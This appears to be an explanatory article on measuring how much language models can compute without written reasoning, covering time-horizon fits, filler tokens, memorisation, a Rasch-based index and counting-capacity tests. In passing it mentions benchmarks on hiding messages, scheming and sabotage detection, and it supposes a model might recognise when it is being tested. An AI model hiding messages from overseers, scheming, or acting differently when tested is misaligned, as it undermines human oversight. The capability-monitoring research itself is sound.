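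OpenAI can turn Astra's reasoning off in its own tests. It reports that Astra can do a much wider range of tasks without reasoning than earlier models could, which supports the outside results. OpenAI has no plans to offer the setting to others, so outsiders still depend on the company for the evidence. A token count would also not reveal recurrent depth, since repeating layers produces no tokens.

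### From a score to minutes of human time

A score of 45 per cent means little unless the reader knows how hard the questions were. One measure of their difficulty is how long people take to answer them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long human experts take, at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, calculates this horizon from more than a hundred software tasks. Researchers have since applied the method to no-CoT tests.

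They record the human time *t* for each question and whether the model answered correctly, then fit a logistic curve, which falls in an S shape from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*k*)

The horizon is *h*, because the probability is one half when *t* = *h*. The slope *k* determines how quickly success falls as questions get longer. For example, a model with a horizon of three minutes and a slope of 1 should solve 75 per cent of one-minute questions and 25 per cent of nine-minute questions. The curve assumes that every doubling of human time divides the odds of success by the same factor, 2^*k*.

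Greenblatt applied the method to 907 mostly easy competition mathematics problems. He had no human times for them, so he asked Claude Opus 4.5 to estimate how long each would take a typical student who had qualified for the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. When he tested Opus 4.5 itself, with each problem printed five times in the prompt, it solved about half of those it had rated at three to four minutes. Of these, it correctly counted the ways to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs, but miscounted the three-digit palindromes that are multiples of 11. Someone who knows to multiply 7 × 5 × 3 can solve the octopus problem in seconds, so the time a problem takes depends on the solver's methods as well as on the problem.

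In *Think Fast* (June 2026), Ward and a larger team covered many more subjects. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, programming, general knowledge, tool use, and safety topics such as hiding messages in text. The human times assume a person with a calculator, pencil and paper. Some came from existing records and some from small trials, and Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest, using human timings as examples.

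GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes. To see how uncertain this estimate was, Ward and colleagues repeated the calculation 10,000 times on random resamples of the benchmarks, questions and answers, with noise added to the human times. The middle 95 per cent of results ran from 0.84 to 62 minutes.

The trend rests on more models and is somewhat more reliable. The horizon doubled every 373 days, with a 95 per cent interval of 167 to 691 days. Overestimating every human time by a factor of two would double every horizon but leave the doubling time unchanged. The doubling time also stayed roughly the same when the team used only questions with measured human times. METR had found a doubling time of 182 days for models allowed to reason and use tools on software tasks. According to Ward and colleagues, the two trends diverged after GPT-4, and most gains since then have come from written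 reasoning.

They think three minutes might be enough for a model to decide whether a situation looks like a test, but probably not to plan a long-term bid for power. They regard their estimates as lower bounds because reasoning models are not usually forced to answer immediately.

They also measured difficulty in reasoning tokens instead of human time. They had o3-mini, an older OpenAI reasoning model, attempt each question eight times and recorded the fewest reasoning tokens it used in a successful attempt. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 could answer about half of the questions for which o3-mini needed around 1,500 tokens. This reasoning-token horizon doubled every 437 days, close to the figure for human time. Tokens seem closer than minutes to a count of reasoning steps, but the number of tokens depends on o3-mini's strategies. It may use hundreds of tokens to derive something that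 another model remembers, and a lucky guess after a short chain of reasoning can make a question look easy. Questions that o3-mini never solved can't be placed on this scale, so Ward and colleagues dropped them.

The minutes in these studies also refer to different kinds of people. Greenblatt's are for a strong mathematics student, METR's for an expert in the task, and *Think Fast*'s for an average person with a calculator. The similar figures for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.5 therefore do not show that the two models are equally capable.

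### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, members of the *Think Fast* team published *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*. They based their main estimate on the 31 public benchmarks with short answers and told Astra that it was in "immediate-recall mode". Other models had received a different prompt, so some of Astra's advantage over them may come from better elicitation, although the team doubted that this harmed the analysis.

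Astra scored at least 98 per cent on ten of the benchmarks. It failed so few long tasks that the data barely constrained the lower end of the curve, which gave a horizon of 2.5 hours with a slope of only 0.276. On this curve, Astra would complete only 80 per cent of one-minute tasks but still complete 27 per cent of tasks that take a person 96 hours. Resampling the data gave a median horizon of 7.2 hours, with an interval from 13 minutes to far longer than any task in the suite.

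The team thought it implausible that Astra could do a day's work without writing anything down. They therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks, with human times from 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. They chose ten to balance the ten on which Astra was nearly perfect. The estimate fell to about 19 minutes, and other choices gave other answers:

| Benchmarks in the calculation | Horizon from the fitted curve | Median of resamples | 95 per cent interval |
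|---|---|---|---|
| 31 real benchmarks | 2.5 hours | 7.2 hours | 13 minutes to no useful upper limit |
| The same, plus one imaginary benchmark at 32 hours | not given | 1.6 hours | 11 minutes to 219 hours |
| The same, plus three at 4, 8 and 16 hours | not given | 43 minutes | 10 minutes to 5.1 hours |
| The same, plus ten at 2 to 96 hours | 18.7 minutes | 22.8 minutes | 8.2 minutes to 1 hour |
| Real benchmarks only, without those where scores did not vary | 9.2 minutes | not given | not given |

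The team concluded from these results that Astra's horizon is between eight minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. *Think Fast* had predicted about seven minutes by 2028.

A commenter objected that the zeros had no basis in the data. Anyone who trusts the logistic curve should also accept its predictions for long tasks, which are not zero. The original curve gives Astra a success rate of about 52 per cent on two-hour tasks, while the first imaginary benchmark assumes it fails them all. The commenter asked what other evidence, if any, supported the zeros.

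The team replied that the curve is also uninformative when a model gets nearly everything right. Astra solves only 15 per cent of KenKen number puzzles and 31 per cent of sudokus, both short tasks, so the team thought it reasonable to assume that it would fail completely at some kinds of much longer task. Adding a single imaginary benchmark at 32 hours lowered the median from 7.2 hours to 1.6. The team admitted that the method was "not super principled" and that the suite needed longer tasks.

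One response was that, although such impossible tasks exist, there may also be tasks of two to four hours on which Astra succeeds more than half the time. On this view, Astra has no well-defined horizon, because its success does not fall along a logistic curve. If it had a horizon, it would probably be above eight minutes.

The results for individual benchmarks support this view. Fitted separately, Astra's horizon was 23 seconds on the Tower of London, a puzzle about rearranging objects in few moves, 2.7 minutes on sudoku, 15 minutes on competition mathematics, and 1.5 hours on a test of detecting sabotage from a record of another model's actions. A person has to read a long record in order, but a transformer processes all of it in parallel, so the hours a person needs do not correspond to a long chain of dependent steps. A pooled horizon averages over such differences and changes with the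 mix of benchmarks. The 19-minute figure is better read as a scenario than as a measurement, because it depends on adding ten imaginary benchmarks to the mix.

The horizon for 80 per cent success is less sensitive to the assumption. It was one minute without the imaginary benchmarks and 1.5 minutes with them, though the first figure has an interval from 5 seconds to 5.5 minutes. Comparing the models on each benchmark avoids converting scores into human time. Astra equalled or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of 37 benchmarks, with a median gain of 12 percentage points. The improvement was large but very uneven. Astra scored 92 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual pattern puzzles, compared with 28 per cent for GPT-5.5, but only 31 per cent on sudoku, compared with 25 per cent.

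The AI Security Institute measured a time horizon on competition mathematics alone. Astra reached 30.9 minutes and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 3.6 minutes, according to the institute's results, which OpenAI published in the system card. Using one subject reduces the variation between tasks, but the result applies only to that subject.

### Filler tokens and repeated questions

A no-CoT test fixes the depth of computation, but the prompt can still change how much computation a model does. Greenblatt put extra tokens between the problem and the answer, usually the numbers from 1 to some limit. In other runs he repeated the problem several times. Neither addition contained any reasoning or new information about the problem.

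For Opus 4.5, counting to 300 raised the score on competition mathematics from 45 to 51 per cent, and printing the problem five times had the same effect. Rows of dots and meaningless Latin worked about as well as numbers. Greenblatt estimates that, for models that could benefit, repeating the problem lengthened the time horizon by a factor of about 1.3.

The gains were larger on a second set of generated arithmetic problems, each with five to seven operations:

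| Model | Arithmetic problem alone | With the numbers 1 to 100 | With the problem printed ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10.5% | 10.3% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.8% | 14.3% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 44.0% | 52.2% | 54.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 31.8% | 68.3% |

Astra gained more from filler on competition mathematics than Opus 4.5 did. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a score of 77.1 per cent without filler, which rose by 12.4 points when the prompt counted to 500 and by 11.6 points when it counted to 1,000. On GPQA Diamond, a set of advanced science questions, counting to 500 raised the score by 3.7 points. On a numerical test of scheming, the score fell by 14 points after only ten filler numbers.

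A problem of 60 tokens followed by 300 filler tokens gives the model 360 positions to compute in instead of 60. The model can use the extra positions to work on several parts of the problem at once, then collect the results through attention at the position that produces the answer. Repeating the problem may also help because the model can use the whole problem when it processes each word of the second copy, but only the words up to that point when it processes the first.

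A single forward pass therefore fixes the number of layers between the input and the answer, but the amount of parallel work still depends on the length of the prompt. Even without filler, the instruction and the ten examples supply positions where the model can do this work. Opus 4.5 solves 45 per cent of these problems in one forward pass with one prompt and 51 per cent with another. Anyone who wants to measure the largest load a model can handle has to try several amounts of filler and report the best result.

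The ability to use the extra positions also seems to depend on training. GPT-4 gained nothing from them, and Greenblatt found the first measurable benefit in Claude 3 Opus. He suggests that models become able to use repeats at a fairly sharp threshold of capability. A later model may score higher in one forward pass because it has learned to spread work over positions that an earlier model didn't use. Greenblatt's data don't show whether filler helps with anything other than arithmetic, since even his word problems involve some arithmetic.

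### How far recall could explain the scores

A model can also answer immediately because it has memorised the answer. Greenblatt first tried well-known sets of competition problems, and Opus 4.5 answered 80 to 90 per cent of them correctly without written reasoning. It did as well on the hard problems as on the easy ones. He took this as strong evidence of memorisation, because a model that worked out the answers should do worse on harder problems.

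He therefore assembled his 907 problems from less exposed sources, mainly American middle-school competitions and obscure Hungarian ones. Opus 4.5's success rate on these fell smoothly as the estimated difficulty rose. Greenblatt still thinks that most of the problems appear somewhere in the training text, though usually not beside their answers. His check would detect a model that had memorised the whole set, but it is less reliable for detecting partial recall, because easy problems may also be repeated most often in the training text, which would produce the same decline.

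Remembered facts can raise a time horizon even when the model has never seen the question. A person may need many minutes to derive a scientific result that the model has memorized, and the model gets credit for all those minutes. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that some of their benchmarks include factual recall. They think their headline figure is a good but imperfect measure of reasoning.

The AI Security Institute warned that the 30.9-minute figure for Astra might be too high because the model had seen some of the problems in training. Subramani suspected the same and wrote new questions that each linked several facts. He ran 24 prompts on Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra did at least as well on every one and often much better. Memorised answers to published problems cannot explain that difference, although the models still had to recall the individual facts. Astra also often failed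 questions that Subramani thought a person who knew the facts could answer in under two minutes, so its half-hour horizon in mathematics does not carry over to these questions.

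## Graded task ladders and ability scores

The time a question takes depends on who answers it and what they already know, so some testers measure difficulty by the size of the task instead. They write a program that generates questions of one type at a chosen size, such as two steps or eight. A rung is a group of questions of one type at one level of difficulty, and a ladder is a series of rungs.

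A task ladder shows the difficulty at which a model starts to fail, which an average score does not. Suppose two models score 50 per cent on a set of arithmetic problems. One solves every problem with up to four operations and none with more, while the other solves half the problems at every length. The first model may have reached a limit on how much it can compute. The second fails for some other reason, because longer problems are no harder for it.

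Generated questions also make recall less likely, since a model cannot have memorised an answer that did not exist during its training. The model may still have learned a procedure for that type of question. Once testers publish the questions, developers of later models may train on them.

### The No-Chain-of-thought Reasoning Index

In September 2026, Nanda published the No-Chain-of-thought Reasoning Index (NCRI), which combines a model's results on many ladders into one number. It is part of *nocot-bench*, and he presented it in the post *Astra can do a concerning amount with no chain of thought*.

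The questions come from 20 banks, each with its own type of task. In one, the model finds the cheapest route through a network. In another, it looks for the single inconsistent figure in a set of business documents. Programs generated most of the questions, but four banks use existing ones: GPQA Diamond, a set of school word problems called GSM1k, and two sets from Canadian mathematics contests. The two contest banks count as one domain, so there are 19 domains in total. Five further banks ask for obscure facts, such as the year of a court case. *The NCRI domains*, a guide to the questions, explains that the index excludes these five because they test recall rather than reasoning.

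The index has 76 rungs. Every model takes the 64 standard ones, which contain 1,652 scored questions, and only the 35 strongest models take the other 12, which are harder. Nanda combines the results with a Rasch model, a formula that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch developed for educational tests. It belongs to item response theory, which estimates people's abilities and the difficulty of questions from the same set of answers. In Nanda's version, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

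P = *c* + (1 − *c*) × sigmoid(*θ* − *b*), where sigmoid(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the rung's difficulty, and *c* is the rung's chance floor, the score expected from guessing. When a model's ability equals a rung's difficulty, the sigmoid is one half, so the model can solve half the questions and guesses the rest. The fitting software estimates the abilities and difficulties that best explain the scores.

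Adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, so the scale needs a fixed point. Nanda sets the average difficulty of the 64 standard rungs to zero and publishes the score as 100 + 14.43 × *θ*. A model that scores 100 has an ability equal to the average difficulty of those rungs. Every ten points doubles the odds of solving a question, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Six of the 284 models score below zero. Their odds on any rung are less than a thousandth of those of a model at 100, because a gap of 100 points is ten doublings.

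### What a score predicts

One bank, called "chain", gives the model a starting number and a list of steps. In one question, the number is 12 and the first step is to subtract 9 if the number is bigger than 10 and otherwise double it. Five more steps follow, each depending on whether the number is even or odd. If a step takes the number above 20, the model must subtract 20. The correct sequence is 12, 3, 8, 4, 2, 1, 10.

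The easiest rung has two or three steps, a difficulty of 0.34 and a chance floor of 0.143. For a model with an ability score of 100, *θ* is zero and the sigmoid of −0.34 is 0.416, so its expected score is 0.143 + 0.857 × 0.416, or about 50 per cent. The hardest standard rung has six to eight steps, a difficulty of 4.83 and a chance floor of 0.286. For the same model, the sigmoid of −4.83 is 0.008 and the expected score is about 29 per cent.

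| Steps in the chain | Chance floor | Model at 100 | Model at 110 | Model at 170 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 14.3% | 50% | 65% | 99% |
| 6 to 8 | 28.6% | 29.2% | 29.7% | 65% |
| 12 | 10.0% | 10.4% | 10.9% | 44% |

Ten extra points of ability score double the odds of solving a question, not counting lucky guesses. This raises accuracy by 15 percentage points on the easiest rung and by half a percentage point on the hardest standard rung.

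The hardest standard rung has only 14 questions. The formula predicts 4.08 correct answers from a model with an ability score of 100 and 4.00 from a model that cannot do the task at all, so this rung helps to place only much stronger models.

The chance floor is also higher than the score expected from random guessing. Nanda sets it to the score from always giving the most common answer, which on this rung is correct four times out of 14. But a model isn't told which answer is most common, and one that guessed at random between 1 and 20 would be right only 5 per cent of the time. The formula cannot predict such a low score, because P never falls below the floor, *c*.

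A wrong intermediate result can also lead to the right answer. In the example above, the correct result of the first step is 3, and adding 5 gives 8. A model that got 16 instead of 3 would halve it and also reach 8.

Adding a model does not change the scores of older ones, because Nanda scores it against the existing rung difficulties without refitting the index. He did refit the whole index for the release of 9 September 2026, which changed every difficulty and score, and scores from earlier releases cannot be converted to the new scale. An NCRI score therefore describes how a model compares with a particular set of rungs and does not measure an amount of computation.

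### One number for an uneven model

The Rasch model assumes that the rungs have the same difficulties for every model. If sudoku is harder than arithmetic for one model, it should be harder for all the others. A model that breaks this pattern still gets a score. For example, on two rungs from different domains, each with a difficulty of zero and no chance of guessing correctly, one model might solve half the questions on each, while another solves 95 per cent on one and 5 per cent on the other. From these rungs alone, the formula gives both models a score of 100, although the second is much stronger than the first in one domain and much weaker in the other.

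Astra seems to be uneven in this way. In the discussion of *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a commenter described its profile in Nanda's results as unusually lopsided. The separate tests behind the time-horizon estimate also show this unevenness. Astra answered every question correctly on an arithmetic benchmark and on a lookup task with up to ten links, where GPT-5.5 had scored 63 per cent overall. On causal reasoning, Astra scored 100 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 44. But Astra scored 24 per cent on crosswords and, as the previous section described, did badly on sudoku and KenKen. Subramani found that even within one type of question, it was good at some chains of facts and bad at others.

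Nanda's rule for choosing the harder rungs may also hide how far ahead the best model is. He kept a rung only if at least two models scored significantly above its chance floor. He rejected 12 of 24 candidates, each because only one model had done so, on the grounds that such a result describes one model, not the field. It would be hard to tell from the formula whether the rung was easier than it looked or the model had an unusual skill. But a new capability would also first appear on rungs where only one model scores above chance.

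A single score is useful for ranking hundreds of models that differ greatly in general ability. It is much less useful for estimating capacity, which has to be counted in steps, cells or documents, so the results on each ladder are more informative there.

### The match with time horizons

Nanda also gave 272 models a 50% time horizon, using a language model's estimates of how long each question would take a person. According to *nocot-bench*, these horizons have a correlation of 0.997 with the index, and a linear correlation of 0.982 when the minutes are put on a logarithmic scale. This looks like strong confirmation from a second method, but the two methods are closely related. The curve used for time horizons can be rewritten as

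P = sigmoid(*k* ln *h* − *k* ln *t*),

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the horizon and *k* is the slope. This is the Rasch formula without guessing. The ability is *k* ln *h*, and the difficulty is *k* ln *t*. The index learns its difficulties from the models' answers, while the time horizon gets them from estimates of human time.

If both calculations use the same answers, they will rank the models in nearly the same order even if the time estimates are poor. In a Rasch model without guessing, when all models take the same questions, a model with more correct answers always receives a higher ability, whatever the difficulties. The same is true of the horizon if every model has the same slope. Randomly shuffling the human times among the questions would then leave the ranking unchanged. Chance floors, missing answers and different slopes weaken this result, but a correlation close to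 1 between ability and horizon would still be unsurprising.

The horizons are almost certainly based on the index's own questions, since hardly any other no-CoT test covers so many models. Ward and colleagues tested only 14, but their benchmarks would provide a more independent check, although they too include GPQA Diamond and GSM1k. Such a check would also have to look at models with similar scores, because almost any two broad tests will agree closely across models that range from barely able to do arithmetic to Astra.

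### Nominal and effective depth

A ladder locates a limit on computation only if higher rungs require more computation. A question's nominal depth is the number of steps it appears to contain, and its effective depth is the number of dependent steps a solver needs. Solvers can sometimes reduce the effective depth by combining steps in parallel, as with the cups in the section on architecture. In the index's questions, nominal and effective depth often differ for simpler reasons.

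Two of the short computer programs whose output models must predict show that a program with fewer loop passes can be harder. One program changes a running total on each of five passes. The size of each change depends only on the pass number, so a solver can work out −1, +12, −3, +24 and −5 independently and then add them up. The other program has only two passes, but what the second does depends on the result of the first. The two-pass rung has a difficulty of 1.90, compared with 0.60 for the five-pass rung. Nanda had redesigned the later rung so that it was based on the number of dependent steps the program actually carries out.

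The arithmetic bank still uses the number of operations as its measure, but its longest expressions are not the hardest. Judging from the structure of the sample questions, one reason may be that operations in separate brackets can be done independently, so the longest chain of dependent operations is much shorter than the total number of operations.

| Operations in the sample expression | Longest chain of dependent operations | Fitted difficulty of the rung |
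|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | 3.68 |
| 16 | 6 | 2.84 |
| 26 | 9 | 3.21 |

The expression with 16 operations has a part that a solver can ignore, because it multiplies −61 by zero. Chain length does not fully explain difficulty, since the expression with 26 operations has the longest chain but not the highest difficulty. These are single examples, though, and each rung contains only 12 to 20 questions, so the fitted difficulties are also uncertain.

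Sudoku has a similar problem. The easiest rung uses six-by-six grids, although four-by-four grids exist. In a sample from this rung, the cell in question is the only blank in its row, so the answer is the row's missing digit and can be found without looking at the rest of the puzzle.

*The NCRI domains* describes "chain" as the cleanest measure of serial depth in the benchmark, but even in chain, steps can cancel out. In a sample question with 12 steps, step 7 doubles the number and step 8 halves it again, whatever the starting number. Steps 11 and 12 cancel in the same way, so at most eight of the 12 steps affect the answer. This may partly explain why difficulty rises by 4.5 from the rung with two to three steps to the rung with six to eight, but by only 0.5 from there to the rung with 12.

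### Reading load and local shortcuts

Each standard question in the potion bank includes a table showing how each of three ingredients changes each of ten colours. The model receives a starting colour and a list of ingredients to stir in, and must name the final colour. The guide calls this a wide lookup with a short dependent chain, because the model must search 30 rules at every stir. The question generator never repeats a colour within a question, so ten colours allow at most nine stirs.

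The guide adds that the effective depth is well below the number of stirs once loops are removed. This is hard to reconcile with the ban on repeated colours, since a sequence without repeats has no loops. In a sample from the harder standard rung, a brown potion turns red with ash, then pink, white and gold with three additions of salt. Anyone who follows the potion has to look up all four changes.

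The fitted difficulties also cast doubt on the idea that reading is the main obstacle. Two of the harder rungs have sample tables with 36 colours instead of ten. Of these, the one with four stirs has a difficulty of 3.13, slightly below the 3.58 of the standard rung whose sample also has four stirs. Going from three stirs to four with the large table adds 1.18 to the difficulty. More than tripling the table therefore seems to matter less than adding one stir, at least for the strong models that took these rungs, though about 20 questions per rung is too few to be sure.

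Other banks contain shortcuts that let a model skip the intended computation. In one, the model has to find the value that occurs most often in a list of sums. On the standard rungs, no wrong value appears more than twice, so the first value to appear three times must be the answer. Nanda later changed the wrong values on a rung with 48 sums so that this shortcut no longer worked.

A solver can answer the questions in a bank of worked calculations by checking each line by itself, although they appear to require following an error from line to line. This works because the instructions guarantee that later lines use earlier results exactly as printed. If line 2 gives 1,750 and line 3 multiplies it by 4 to get 6,970, the error is in line 3, wherever the 1,750 came from. A simple program that checks lines this way solves all the questions on the harder, unscored rungs.

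In a third bank, the model looks for a wrong distance between markers on a trail. It can often find the error by checking groups of three markers, and this method works on a larger share of the questions as the list grows. The fitted difficulty still rises with the length of the list, from 0.41 to 3.37. Models may not have learned the method, or they may struggle to find the right three markers in a longer list.

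### Varying the kinds of load separately

Gao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *X-RAY*, try to measure a question's load from its logical structure. A language model translates an ordinary problem into a set of formal constraints. Programs called solvers then check that the problem has exactly one answer. Gao and colleagues describe each problem with four numbers:

- width, the number of constraints that must hold at once
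- depth, the amount of nesting, such as one condition inside another
- coupling, the extent to which constraints share variables
- dependency length, the smallest number of linked steps that lead to the answer.

They can edit the formal version to increase one of these while keeping the others the same. For example, one problem is to count the numbers below 1,000 that are divisible by 3 and contain only the digits 2, 3, 5 and 7. Requiring the sum of the digits to be prime adds a constraint, which increases the width. Gao and colleagues call this refinement because it removes possible answers without changing the form of the problem.

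However, greater width does not always mean more work. Suppose a question about primes adds the condition that the sum of the digits be divisible by 3. A number is divisible by 3 whenever its digit sum is, and the only prime divisible by 3 is 3 itself, so no other number qualifies. A solver who notices this has less to do than without the extra condition. Formal verification guarantees that the answer is correct, but not that a question with more constraints takes more computation.

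Gao and colleagues mainly claim that models handle refinement fairly well but often fail at restructuring, where a change alters the form of the problem. Their example of restructuring is a puzzle about which amounts a person can make with a given set of stamps. As they let more features of the puzzle vary, the range of versions that OpenAI's GPT-4o could solve shrank much faster than the range o4-mini could solve. But they illustrate refinement with the number problem and restructuring with the stamps, so the contrast could come from the difference between the puzzles. A clearer experiment would make both kinds of change to the same puzzle.

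They also compared eight models on familiar problems and on modified versions. These four models, all from 2024 or 2025, show the pattern:

| Model | School mathematics, original | School mathematics, modified | Physics, original | Physics, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98% | 71% | 89% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 66% | 76% | 44% |
| o4-mini | 99% | 81% | 80% | 69% |
| GPT-5 | 98% | 80% | 76% | 70% |

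The models score almost the same on the original mathematics problems but differ by up to 14 points on the modified ones. In physics, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 13 points higher than GPT-5 on the original problems but 24 points lower on the modified ones. Claude may have memorised some of the originals. But the modified problems also have a different structure, so the drop could reflect a heavier load, and the scores alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

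Gao and colleagues then mapped accuracy against measures taken from the solvers, including reasoning depth and expression complexity. Raising either one alone usually had a modest effect, but accuracy collapsed when both rose. They conclude that the two multiply each other's effects.

On a Rasch curve, two loads can lower accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects, even if their contributions to difficulty just add up. If a model's ability exceeds a question's difficulty by 4, it succeeds 98 per cent of the time. A load that adds 2 to the difficulty lowers this to 88 per cent. Two such loads together lower it to 50 per cent, a fall of 48 percentage points rather than the 20 expected from adding their separate effects. To test whether two kinds of load interfere with each other, testers therefore have to compare the odds of success as well as the percentages.

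Gao and colleagues, unlike Nanda, let the models write out their reasoning, so they could inspect what went wrong. They read 100 incorrect answers each from o4-mini and GPT-4o. Of o4-mini's answers, 34 had correct logic but wrong arithmetic, 34 lost track of a longer derivation, and 27 added a condition that was not in the question. GPT-4o lost track in 51 answers and made arithmetic errors in 17. Losing track is the error most likely to come from a limit on load, and it accounts for only about a third of o4-mini's failures and about half of GPT-4o's.

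## Tests that load memory until it fails: counting and n-back

A model may fail at a long derivation because it had too much to keep in memory or because it misapplied a rule. Testers can rule out many rule errors by choosing a task that needs almost no knowledge and making it longer until the model fails. If the model handles the short versions, it has understood the question, so memory load is a more likely cause of failure on the long ones. The model may also fail because the procedure it used on the short versions doesn't extend to longer ones.

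In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) use counting for this purpose. They give a model a string such as "a, a, a, a" and ask how many times "a" occurs.

### Why the items are identical

A model adding a list of different numbers can write down a subtotal and continue from there, because a note such as "512 after the 47" identifies a place in the input. In a string of 300 identical letters, "150 so far" does not show which letter was the 150th, so the model would have to recount to find it. It also cannot skip any letters, because every letter affects the count.

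This does not prove that notes are useless. A transformer also gets information about each token's position, so it has some way to tell identical letters apart. The known limits on depth do not rule out counting either, since the threshold gates described earlier count their inputs. Dai and Fan know of no theorem that predicts or rules out counting to any particular length in deployed commercial models, so they measured it.

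### Where the count breaks

Models were asked to count one string of each length, in ascending order, up to 3,000 items, with no tools and at most 8,192 tokens of output. Only an exact count was scored as correct. The length at the first mistake is a poor measure of the limit, because in 284 of 296 measurements the model later counted a longer string correctly.

Dai and Fan instead define counting capacity as the longest sequence up to which a model usually returns the exact count. They assume that the model has one success rate, above one half, up to some length and another, below one half, beyond it. Suppose a cut after the first *k* of *n* lengths leaves *c*₁ right answers below it and *c*₂ above it. The probability of the whole record is then

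*p*₁^(*c*₁) × (1 − *p*₁)^(*k* − *c*₁) × *p*₂^(*c*₂) × (1 − *p*₂)^(*n* − *k* − *c*₂),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of right answers on the two sides. The capacity is the cut that makes this probability highest.

For example, suppose a model answers questions about 1 to 16 items. It gets the first ten right except for a slip at 7, and the last six wrong except for a lucky answer at 14. The probability of this record is about 0.0026 with a cut after 10 and 0.0012 with a cut just before the first mistake, so the capacity is 10. Using separate success rates before and after the cut must also make the record more than *n* times as probable as using a single rate. Here *n* is 16 and the ratio is about 100, so the record meets this requirement.

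Guessing helps very little under this rule. A model that always answers 50 is right at only one length.

### What 205 models can count to

Dai and Fan tested 205 models, many of them with reasoning both on and off. In the measurements that ended because of wrong answers rather than an exhausted token budget, models lost count at a median of 50 items. The highest capacity was 627 items, for Claude Opus 4 with reasoning on. The median model loses count after 0.045 per cent of the text it can take in.

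The collapse is abrupt. Claude Fable 5, with a capacity of 317, got at least 80 per cent of answers right at 313 items but at most 20 per cent at 345. In the typical model that Dai and Fan rescanned, the same drop in accuracy took place over a range of loads about a tenth the size of the model's capacity. Other kinds of load do not always produce such a break. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) tested 20 models with up to 500 instructions at once. OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed almost all of them up to some number and then got rapidly worse, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined in a straight line, so no single load marks their limit.

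The counting limit is also fairly reproducible. When Dai and Fan rescanned ten models around the break, each model's results had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 7 per cent of its capacity. Full scans vary more and can differ from one another by 20 to 30 per cent. A model's wrong answers are distinctive enough to identify it. A reseller offered access to Claude models under several names, and all eight that Dai and Fan scanned gave nearly the same answers. The operator later confirmed that they were all the same model.

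Capacity has grown more slowly than the length of text models accept. Median capacity rose from 35 for models released in 2023 to 56 for those released in 2026, a factor of 1.6, while the median length of text grew about 80-fold. But the 2023 figure comes from only four models. Since 2024, median capacity has doubled, from 27 to 56, and the length of text has grown about eightfold.

Some newer models fail at much lower counts than their predecessors. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 620 items, Opus 4.7 about 157, and Opus 5 between 132 and 179. From Opus 4.6 to 4.8, scores on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 rose while counting capacity fell. Counting therefore does not measure a general reasoning capacity that grows as models improve.

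### The same count with other symbols

A system that counted abstract items would do equally well with any symbol. Dai and Fan tried 11 combinations of item and separator on 16 models. Five of the models show how much the results differ:

| Model | "a" with commas | "aa" with commas | "a" with spaces | "a" with section signs (§) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 370 | 428 | 141 | 42 |
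| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 351 | 293 | 217 | 349 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89 | 84 | 42 | 19 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 55 | 5 | 50 | 18 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12 | 15 | 11 | 10 |

Differences between models explain 77 per cent of the variance in log capacity, with an interval of 50 to 88 per cent. The choice of symbols explains 6 per cent, and the rest comes from noise and from symbols that affect some models more than others. The number of tokens per item explains almost none of the variation in capacity within a model.

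The 77 per cent is good evidence that models differ consistently, but much weaker evidence about whether any one model has a fixed limit. The share is high partly because the models' capacities are so far apart. Claude Sonnet 4.6 counts 30 times as far as DeepSeek V3.2 when commas separate the letters. Among six open-weight models with more similar capacities, the model explains only 39 per cent and the symbols explain 30 per cent.

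Claude Sonnet 5 counts to 89 with commas but only to 19 with section signs, so its limit changes with the prompt. The failure at 19 reflects a poor strategy for that separator, not a lack of capacity. The maximum may also be higher than 89. Dai and Fan found no instruction that raised a model's capacity, but they describe their search as narrow.

Gemini 3.7 Flash's results also depended heavily on what it was asked. Of its 47 errors past the break in one scan, 32 were exactly 100 too low, which left the last digit correct. When Dai and Fan asked only for the last digit, the model was right on 233 of 240 questions, up to 479 items, although it had stopped giving reliable full counts at 367. A tester who asked only for the last digit would have found no limit in this range.

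### Why written reasoning adds little

Dai and Fan compared capacity with reasoning on and off in the 77 models for which they could confirm that switching it off had worked. The median change in capacity was zero, even though reasoning used 224 times as many tokens in the median pair. The middle half of the changes ranged from a loss of three items to a gain of seven.

Some effects were much larger than the median. DeepSeek V3.2 counted to 12 without reasoning and to at least 70 with it. Sixteen models ran out of tokens while reasoning. Quadrupling the token budget brought the median change to just one item, though ten of the 16 still had no measurable limit. Written reasoning seems to replace one way of counting with another that has its own limit, which may be higher or lower.

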